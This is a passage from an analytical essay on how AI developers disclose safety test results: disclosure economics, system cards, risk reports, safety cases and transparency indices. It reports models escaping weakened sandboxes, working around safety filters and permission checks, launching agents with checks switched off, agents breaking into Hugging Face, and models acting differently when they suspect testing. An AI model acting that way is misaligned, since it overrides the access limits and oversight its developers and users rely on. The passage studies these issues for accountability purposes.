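Suppose first that the chance of the greater harm is 75%. The expected harm is then 5.5, so customers who value the product at 5 don't buy it unless they hear good news. Under a duty to disclose, a test raises a firm's expected profit by 0.175, which is less than the cheapest test costs, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure, a test raises expected profit by 0.218, so firms whose tests cost less than that run them. Some of those firms find the lesser harm and announce it, so more customers can buy with confidence. Welfare (the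 value customers get from the product minus the harm and all costs) is 0.163 under voluntary disclosure and 0.15 under the duty.

If the chance of the greater harm is only 20%, the ranking reverses, and welfare is higher with the duty (0.79) than without it (0.70). Firms with cheap tests now run them under either rule, so the duty causes no loss of information. Without the duty, firms that find the greater harm keep quiet, and customers who value the product at 5 buy it and suffer harm worth 6.

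Polinsky and Shavell found no simple rule for telling these kinds of market apart. AI looks more like the example with the 20% chance, because customers generally don't wait for reassuring test results before using a new model. People were using Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before Google published its safety results. The examples also leave out harm to people other than the customer. That could be most of the harm from AI, and it makes concealing a bad result worse for society.

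The firms in the model also differ from AI developers in that they can do nothing to make a product safer after a bad test. An AI developer can add safeguards, which gives it a reason to test that no disclosure rule removes. But a bad result can create expensive obligations, such as the extra security in OpenAI's 2023 framework. A developer that expects both these costs and publicity might run an easier test or put less effort into it. The model shows that a disclosure duty could have this effect, but it is not evidence that any AI company has responded that way.

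### Requiring the test as well

The problem goes away if the firm has to test anyway. Polinsky and Shavell say that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information about risk, it should require them to disclose what they have. Governments usually know too little to regulate this perfectly. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not to test them with a heavier rider or to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers have to test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they do not have to test for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic.

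A duty to test therefore covers only the tests it specifies, and AI test results are unusually sensitive to how the tests are run. A developer could have met a general duty to test for hacking ability by using Meta's original method, which made models look far weaker than Project Zero's redesigned tools did. To remove the incentive to stay ignorant, the rule would have to specify which version of the model to test, with what tools and how much effort, and someone would have to check compliance. The rule would also need frequent revision, because a test that has become too easy for a model reveals little about what the model can do.

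Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was, can also give the firm a reason to publish bad results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers who expect full compensation need not care how risky the product is, so it makes no difference to them whether disclosure is mandatory. But if customers can reduce the harm by taking precautions, and can lose their compensation by failing to, the firm wants to disclose the risk. It pays for the harm and loses sales when precautions are a burden, so it wants customers to take the right ones.

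Grossman's warranties work in a similar way. A seller who cannot prove that a product is good can promise to pay if it fails, and buyers will be suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover.

These arguments assume that the firm can pay and that the victim can show what caused the harm. Both conditions may hold when AI software deletes a customer's database. But victims of a large cyberattack might not know that the attacker had used a model, and the losses could exceed what a developer could pay. Under ordinary negligence law, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure arises again.

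### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

The assumption that disclosure is free is plainly false, because some results would help attackers or competitors and others bring bad publicity, as Anthropic found with the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5. In the cost model, these drawbacks are enough for a company to keep its worst results private even when everyone knows the results exist.

Readers can verify some published results but not others. Grossman contrasts a seller who states a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. A score on a public test, with the exact model and settings named, is close to the diamond's weight, while a company's statement that it has tested its model rigorously is closer to the doctor's claim. Many published results fall in between. For example,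 Anthropic's summary of its staff survey was precise, but readers could not have discovered the miscount.

Polinsky and Shavell suggest that a firm can make its results credible by having a reputable independent body attest to them. An outside evaluator could do that for AI if it has enough access.

Readers know roughly what developers test for. They can be fairly sure, for example, that a leading company has tested a new model for help with cyberattacks, but much less sure that it ran a particular test on the version it released, as Zvi's doubts about the o1 system card show. Readers may also be unsure whether a company that has published nothing by release day is hiding a result or is just late.

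The assumption that a firm gains by looking safer is also doubtful in some cases, because readers disagree about which results are bad. Unravelling requires everyone to agree on which results are better. A policymaker could reasonably read Google's cyberattack warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro as a sign of danger, while a security company might read it as a reason to buy. A developer may therefore be willing to publish a frightening capability result. It has less to gain from publishing evidence that its safeguards fail or that its model disobeys instructions, since no reader would count that in its favour. It may have little commercial reason to publish such evidence when the people at risk are not its customers.

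This suggests that developers will volunteer a bad result when readers expect a specific test and can check the answer, and when the result is better than readers would guess from silence. They are least likely to volunteer a very bad result from a test that nobody outside knew about. Some disclosures do not fit this pattern, such as Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its bioweapon filters. Nobody outside the company seems to have been expecting it, so Anthropic could apparently have kept quiet without arousing suspicion. It must have had reasons that the model leaves out. For example, it may have wanted a reputation for candour or feared a leak.

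### A public record that a test took place

Of the failed assumptions, the easiest to fix may be that readers know whether a firm has tested. A public record could show that a developer ran a named test on a named version of a model, and when, without giving the result. This would disclose much less than a full report and is unlikely to help an attacker.

A record of which tests each firm has run could still have a large effect. If half of firms have tested, readers without a record put every silent firm at 0.41. With a record, they put a firm that has not tested at 0.5, the true average for such firms, and they know that any other silent firm has a result it does not want to show. If disclosure is free and readers are sceptical, those firms publish one after another, as in Grossman's example. If publication costs something, the firms with the worst results will stay silent, but a customer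 or journalist at least knows what to ask for. The record also helps Milgrom's overloaded buyer, who can see that a developer ran 20 tests and is advertising five.

Like a duty to disclose, a record that covers only the tests a company chooses to run could reduce the number of tests. In the model, when half of firms test and readers cannot tell which, a firm would pay up to 0.17 for a test, because it could publish a good result and hide a bad one among the untested firms. With a complete record, that gain falls to zero, because a tested firm ends up at 0.5 on average, the same as an untested firm.

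This is probably too pessimistic for AI, because in the model, untested products are assumed to be no worse than average. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if firms already have some idea of their own risk, customers will take a decision not to test as a sign that the product is more harmful than average. AI developers do have some idea, from earlier models and from watching the new one in training. A record could list the tests expected of every frontier model and mark each as done or not done, so that a missing test would count against the company.

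Someone has to check that the record is complete. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor cannot certify that a firm has no hidden results, because the auditor may be unable to find out, whereas a state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. An outside evaluator or a government test institute can vouch for the tests it ran. A reliable record of tests that a developer ran alone and never mentioned would need either a legal power to demand the files or evaluators with nearly the same access as the company's own staff.

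## What developers publish

Developers still publish most of their safety results in system cards. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al.) proposed cards of one or two pages, and they have since grown to more than 200. A card describes one model at the time of its release, so developers have added other documents to cover later results, risk across the whole company, and incidents.

### Inside one system card

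On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A single system card covers both, so readers need to check which one each result describes.

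Anthropic described its usual practice in the *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The company takes several snapshots of a model during training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, but the published figures describe the final model unless it states otherwise. It tests Mythos to see what the model can do and Fable to see what an ordinary user will experience. This is close to the distinction between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results, but Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 inconsistently, as having "more permissive safeguards" on page 2 and "no safeguards" on page 12. Readers can't tell from either phrase exactly which filters were running during a test.

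Anthropic ran most of the tests for the 5.1 card itself. For the 5.2 models, AISI, METR and Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside testers do not always get the version that customers get. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released one.

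To measure skill at finding security flaws, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. The model rediscovered 89.6% of them, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, a Claude model from September. Anthropic had switched off Opus's safeguards for this comparison, which might otherwise have blocked some of its work and widened the gap. Help Net Security reports the improvement as 10.2%, which is relative to Opus's score and equals 8.3 percentage points.

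For the second result, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running tests. It used more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. The figure was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The third result comes from a biology exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to produce research reports in two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced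 with Opus 5.5. However, no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

All of these comparisons are between Anthropic's own models. When Anthropic compares a Claude model with a competitor's, it usually takes the other model's score from the competitor's publications or a public leaderboard, so the test conditions may differ.

Readers also need to know how the developer chose the test questions. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reports a score called "not_unsafe", which measures how often a model avoids output that the company's policies forbid. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had not yet handled well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

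Failure rates from real use can make a large number of failures look negligible. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety filters and faulty permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. But Anthropic's summary does not include the number of completions monitored. If there were ten million, 0.01% would be 1,000 cases.

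### From a score to a decision

Anthropic uses the biology results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The company reported that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

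The scores alone could not have settled whether the model met the CB-2 threshold. A rise from 8.4 to 15 working days suggests that the model saves people more time, while CB-2 is about whether it can replace an expert. Zvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have met the threshold. Without that number, readers cannot tell how close the model came, and Anthropic could report higher numbers in every new card and reach the same conclusion each time.

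The definition of a threshold can also change. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi discussed an earlier system card and objected that Anthropic had narrowed CB-2, its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered models that significantly help people trying to create such weapons, but now covered only models that can replace world-leading specialists, a harder test to meet. In its policy Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the card it called it a clarification. A reader comparing two successive models that fell short of CB-2 therefore needs to know whether Anthropic used the same definition for both.

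Developers sometimes don't treat a score as decisive even when it reaches a threshold. Anthropic tests whether a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the company's "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy and its targets were simulated people. These are fair reasons for caution, since a model could do well on such a test without being able to manipulate real people. However, Anthropic still does not know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

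The main dispute about the 5.2 card concerns AI research. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A few days before Zvi reviewed the 5.2 card, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Zvi argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently deny that the threshold applied. METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Zvi thinks the two models are reasonably close in capability. The estimate doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, but 1.9 is too close to 2 to justify much confidence in Anthropic's denial.

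Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Based on the same capability results, it released the model in two forms, one for the general public with strict filters and one for approved organisations with fewer restrictions. Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor, although Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

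OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) eight days later. It judged that both models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. Astra was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi credits the company for admitting this. OpenAI's 2023 framework barred it from releasing a model with a post-mitigation grade above medium. The 2026 grades instead describe capabilities, and OpenAI released both models with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. A customer therefore cannot tell from a "Critical" grade alone how dangerous the product is with those safeguards in place.

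### Results after release

Developers can revise a system card after publishing it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) on 9 September. In the revision, the company explained which tests it had built after training the model and added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

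Anthropic also logs changes to its system cards. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one correction lowered a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another changed a reference to "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models", to match the promise in an earlier card. The second correction could matter much more because it affects which models the promise covers.

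OpenAI launched its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025 to share test results on an ongoing basis, since its system cards describe results at launch. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*, the hub covered how often models made things up, how likely they were to produce harmful content and how easily people could get round their safeguards. Repeated results can show customers whether a model has become less safe since launch. But the hub used tests already in the system cards, and OpenAI described them as only one part of its decision-making, so a reader would still need the card to find out why the company had released a model.

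OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now gathers its system cards, addenda and updates. It published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two smaller releases, on 7 October, and an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Both have many of the same headings as a full card, including jailbreaks, hallucinations and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads). Each document puts the explanation next to the scores, but anyone looking for a trend has to collect the figures from several documents.

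### Risk reports and safety cases

A risk report covers all of a company's models, while a system card covers a new one. Anthropic began publishing risk reports regularly under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it adopted in February 2026. That version puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic has to discuss how the model affects the previous risk report.

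In the 5.1 card, Anthropic repeated the higher estimate of misalignment risk from its August risk report. It cited uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not a bad score for Mythos 5.1. A risk report can include this kind of evidence, which may concern several models or the company's own procedures. But the report is less useful to a customer choosing between two models, and it can soon be out of date. Anthropic released the 5.1 models on 1 September, at most a month after the August report.

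A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so it has to reach a conclusion. Critics can attack its specific premises, as DeepMind's reviewers did when they found two accidents that contradicted one of them. But people who have to argue that a system is safe may pay less attention to evidence that it isn't.

Redwood Research, in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, argues that companies should concentrate on publishing evidence about risk. It doubts that they will write safety cases that hold up against the most serious risks. A company would very likely carry on even if its researchers could not make a good case, so the researchers would be under pressure to write one that made the company look as good as possible. Redwood accepts that companies could also play down the danger in a risk report, but thinks that asking researchers for the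 strongest evidence on both sides would help.

Redwood also points out that experts disagree a great deal about the risks of powerful AI, so they need evidence they can judge for themselves. Its ideal risk report would include incidents, security failures, broken commitments, interviews with staff and any risks the company could not rule out, but would not have to state an overall level of risk. Independent reviewers would comment on the report and check what the company had removed from the public version. Redwood thinks it would not be enough to check that a company has followed its own safety policy, because current policies are weak and vague.

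Redwood itself raises the main objection, which is that developers should have the burden of proof. Evidence about a new model will probably be sparse, and the company can hide bad evidence or avoid looking for it. If the company only has to report the evidence, the public may conclude that there is no compelling evidence of risk, which sounds like a reason to continue, whereas if it has to make a safety case and can't, the public will conclude that nobody has shown the model to be safe, and that sounds like a reason to stop.

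Redwood agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. However, it expects that emphasising safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and it doubts that pointing out their flaws would lead to strong action. Employees might also become less likely to look for evidence of risk. Redwood suggests that developers should announce when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They could also include a safety case in the risk report for reviewers to criticise.

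That compromise seems sensible while publication is voluntary. A burden of proof means little if nobody can stop a company that fails to meet it, and the evidence is then more useful to outsiders than a weak argument. The objection would be much stronger if a regulator could block a release, because failing to make its case would then have consequences for the company. Calling a document a risk report also doesn't ensure that its authors will be impartial. Anthropic's miscount of its staff survey was in a risk report, and the error favoured the company's conclusion.

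A full risk report with outside review would be expensive, so Redwood is sympathetic to requiring one only when AI reaches a certain level. One possible trigger is AI that makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times faster. METR's estimate of 1.9 suggests that Anthropic may already have reached that point, though the estimate is for AI research and development more broadly. Redwood wants companies to pilot the reports well before they become essential.

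### Incident reports

Incident reports can reveal problems that safety evaluators had not thought to test for. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026, describes a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 5.1 card contains a much shorter report, in which Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and said it was reporting it for transparency.

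An incident proves that a failure can happen. To estimate how likely that failure is, readers would also need to know how many times the model did similar work without trouble and how many incidents the company might have missed.

Developers can use an incident to design a new test. OpenAI gave Astra difficult hacking problems with a honeypot, an opportunity the model was supposed to leave alone, and measured whether Astra took it. The company clarified in its September revision of the Astra card how this test related to the Hugging Face incident and to the model's training. Readers need that information because a model trained on similar situations might pass the test without being more reliable elsewhere.

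### What readers need in order to interpret a result

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues propose a common format for reporting AI test results. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run, build or use evaluations. Their system collects published results automatically, because earlier attempts to make evaluators fill in extra forms had not caught on.

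The format replaces a bare score with a path of up to five levels: the family of tests, any combined index that includes the test, the test itself, the subset of questions, and the scoring rule. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is its accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. The system also shows whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and flags missing settings, gaps in the documentation, and results that may not be comparable.

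Reuel and colleagues applied this to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models, counting each model's result on a particular measure as one case. In 96.5% of cases, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Most of these results come from general benchmarks, and the format fits Anthropic's bug-finding score better than its biology exercise, where the conclusion depends on expert judgement.

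STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, deals with that kind of judgement more directly. It stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports" and initially covers chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to explain what a test measures, how they ran it and how the results affected their conclusions about the model. A developer that followed it closely would have to explain how the biology scores led to the decision on CB-2, which Zvi found unclear in the 5.2 card. Reuel and colleagues rate STREAM as a partial or indirect reporting framework and treat a format for each test's raw records as outside its scope.

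Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada offers less detailed guidance that applies to almost any evaluation. The department asks developers to report five things at a minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. Under these headings it asks, among other things, whether people checked the work of an automated grader and whether a test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between models. It also warns that public test questions can end up in a model's training data. For the bug-finding test, readers would want to know how many of the 1,829 vulnerabilities were public before the cutoff date for Mythos 5.2's training data.

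The table below applies the Canadian minimum to Help Net Security's report that Mythos 5.2 escaped its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios.

| Minimum information | What the news report includes | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the model would escape a sandbox | Which real uses the weakened sandbox represents |
| Method | More than 1,800 scenarios, most solvable only by escaping | The number of attempts at each scenario, and how Anthropic identified an escape |
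| Model and settings | Mythos 5.2, with four other Claude models for comparison | The exact version, its tools, and whether its instructions prohibited leaving the sandbox |
| Limits | The model suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did | A confidence interval, and the escape rate when it voiced no suspicion |
| Conflict of interest | Anthropic tested its own model | Whether anyone outside the company checked the scoring |

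A full card has space for these details, but most people will see the percentage without them.

A reader can estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 4.0% around Mythos 5.2's 3.1%, assuming Anthropic counted each of 1,800 scenarios once and the outcomes were independent. Opus 5.5's 3.3% is inside that range, so the test isn't good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is less likely to escape than Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.1's 21% is far outside it, so chance can't explain the improvement from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2.

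However, the model's suspicion that it was being tested might explain some of this result. A model that thinks it is in a test may stay inside the sandbox but behave differently in real use, and Anthropic says this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict. The escape rate in runs where the model voiced no suspicion would help, though a model can also suspect a test without mentioning it.

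## How complete and reliable the published results are

Anthropic published its sandbox figures, so readers can question them. Many developers publish nothing comparable. Several groups have counted what developers leave out or graded them on what they disclose, and other groups have started testing the models themselves.

### How many models come with a result

The largest count covers 857 models that nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported it in October 2026, according to The Indian Express. SemiAnalysis looked for a specific test result tied to a named model, on anything from toxicity and privacy to dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It found a qualifying result for 31 models (3.6%), and only nine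 of the 857 (1.1%) had one at or before launch.

The 3.6% is easy to misread because it gives a minor release from 2021 the same weight as a flagship from 2026, and because the period starts two years before the White House pledges. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of the models, but the companies may have tested them privately. Outside organisations also do some testing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that CAICT, a Chinese research institute, invited companies to register their models for assessment in June and July 2026. It planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

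SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results on all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more worrying because it covers only the most capable models, so old and minor releases do not affect it.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less. The closest to a comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, examined one flagship model from each of nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table below shows where it found published results.

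| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Automating AI research | Deception and misalignment | Tests with safeguards removed or reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
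| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One benchmark score, not presented as a risk assessment | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

The four companies at the bottom include Mistral, which is French, so the gap is not only a Chinese one. All four produce open models that anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall such a model or add a filter to every copy, so people outside the company arguably need its test results more.

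A "yes" in the table means only that the developer published something. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests. It described the changes but referred readers to a report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for details of the tests. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These controlled experiments compare what people can do with and without a model's help, and are probably the most direct evidence of whether the model makes an attack easier. Anthropic had run them on its previous model, Opus 4.6.

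### What the grades measure

Public rankings of AI companies are easy to mistake for rankings of their test results, but most of them measure something broader.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they make public about their models, and safety is only part of that. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The drop does not prove that any particular company became less open, because an average can also fall when an index adds more secretive companies or harder questions.

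Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM and Writer, took the top three places. This fits the economic argument that firms disclose more when customers would notice their silence, since a business can ask for documents before it buys. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The index's compilers suspect that these five want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part.

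The Future of Life Institute grades safety practices as a whole. Seven reviewers considered 37 indicators in six areas, decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five scored below 1, and Mistral came last with 0.33.

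Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, one of the six areas, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. But the indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey, how it lobbied on AI laws and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a developer could publish all its test results and still lose marks. The grades for risk assessment are a better guide to testing because they cover assessments that companies carried out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in that area.

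According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models. That complaint may be fair for some of the 37 indicators, but it does not explain why Mistral had no published results on whether its flagship model could help with a biological or cyber attack, since a company can also run those tests on an open model.

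A more serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it relies mainly on what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It often cannot tell a company with poor safety practices from one that has good practices but doesn't disclose them.

A third assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), graded only what companies promise. It scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored higher without inventing new practices.

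Stelling and colleagues based these percentages on whether a commitment was present, not on whether the company kept it, so a company with a thin policy might still test its models thoroughly. The commitments can also change. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model came close to a dangerous threshold. Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after the grading appeared, so its 34% score is for a policy that is no longer in force.

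The grading helps explain why published results are hard to interpret. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. A reader who learns a model's score on a weapons test therefore has nothing definite to compare it with.

### Results with safeguards or without them, but not both

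Readers need test results for a model both with and without its safeguards, but a developer can publish detailed results for only one of the two. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, compared what companies had reported for each. OpenAI had reported both for o1. Anthropic had reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, but none for the versions with safeguards. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta had summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks in a sentence saying it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation of R1 at all.

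To show why a model's dangerous knowledge and its safeguards both matter, they tested four models themselves. They could not get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

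OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the questions testing dangerous knowledge correctly, so they looked equally dangerous by that measure. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the harmful requests, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it had answered only 45% of the questions correctly. A reader who saw only the compliance rates would have treated o1 and Gemini as equally safe, although o1 had much more dangerous knowledge that its safeguards needed to block. Bowen and colleagues chose their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance arbitrarily and did not present the exercise as a formal safety evaluation, but it still shows that readers need both numbers.

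Some of these criticisms are now out of date. Anthropic tests its models with and without safeguards. Meta published only one sentence on Llama 3.1 but a full report on Muse Spark, in which it rated the chemical and biological risk "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them. The criticism of Google still seems partly right, since the Future of Life Institute lists no test of Gemini 3.1 Pro without safeguards. DeepSeek has not improved on this point, as the institute found no dangerous-capability results for V4 either.

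### Scores that do not support the conclusion

In 2025 developers often published a score and a verdict without explaining how the score led to the verdict. OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but could not yet do so. It had given o3 four biology tests. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test was becoming too easy. These results would look much the same if o3 could already give novices that help. OpenAI did not explain why it believed o3 could not, or what result would have changed its mind.

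Google shared results from six multiple-choice tests to support its view that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous in this area, but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's results on tests in three simulated computer networks only as "generally higher" than those of Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three tests. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4 did not have dangerous hacking abilities, and readers could not tell whether this was correct.

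Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, tracked safety claims like these until September 2025. The Future of Life Institute credits his work as an inspiration for its index.

A weak test can also make a verdict look better supported than it is. The most dramatic example is Project Zero's rerun of Meta's hacking tests, which produced far higher scores. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on a set of AI research tasks when Anthropic tested it, but had earlier scored 0.51 on the same tasks when METR tested it. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. In practice people can try again and keep the best answer, so the second figure is probably closer to what the model could do for them.

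By mid-2026 the leading developers were explaining their methods more fully. OpenAI, for example, explained that it counted a hacking challenge as solved if GPT-5.5 succeeded within 12 attempts. It also compared the model's biology results with numerical thresholds set in advance, and acknowledged that GPT-5.5 exceeded the baselines on some knowledge tests. This addresses much of the criticism of its o3 card.

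Other conclusions are still hard to check. Anthropic based its conclusion that Opus 4.7 could not automate AI research partly on a company official's judgement of how close the model was to replacing staff. xAI published scores for Grok 4.1 without assigning the model a risk level. The Future of Life Institute found that numerical thresholds remained rare across the industry. Zvi had asked what score would put a Claude model over the CB-2 threshold, and the question was still unanswered in November.

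### Late and missing reports

The best-known cases of late and missing reports also date from 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Transformer pointed out that during those weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model or found anything dangerous. A bad result would have come too late to affect customers' decision to start using the model.

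It is difficult to say how often companies now release models without publishing test results at launch. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it began releasing the model. The Future of Life Institute's survey covers only one flagship per company, so it would miss a secondary model released without a card. SemiAnalysis recorded timing and found that 22 of the 31 Chinese models with a published result had none at launch.

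A report published on release day can also be late for some risks. If a model might sabotage research or escape control inside the company, the danger begins when staff start using it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may be no better.

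### What outsiders can test for themselves

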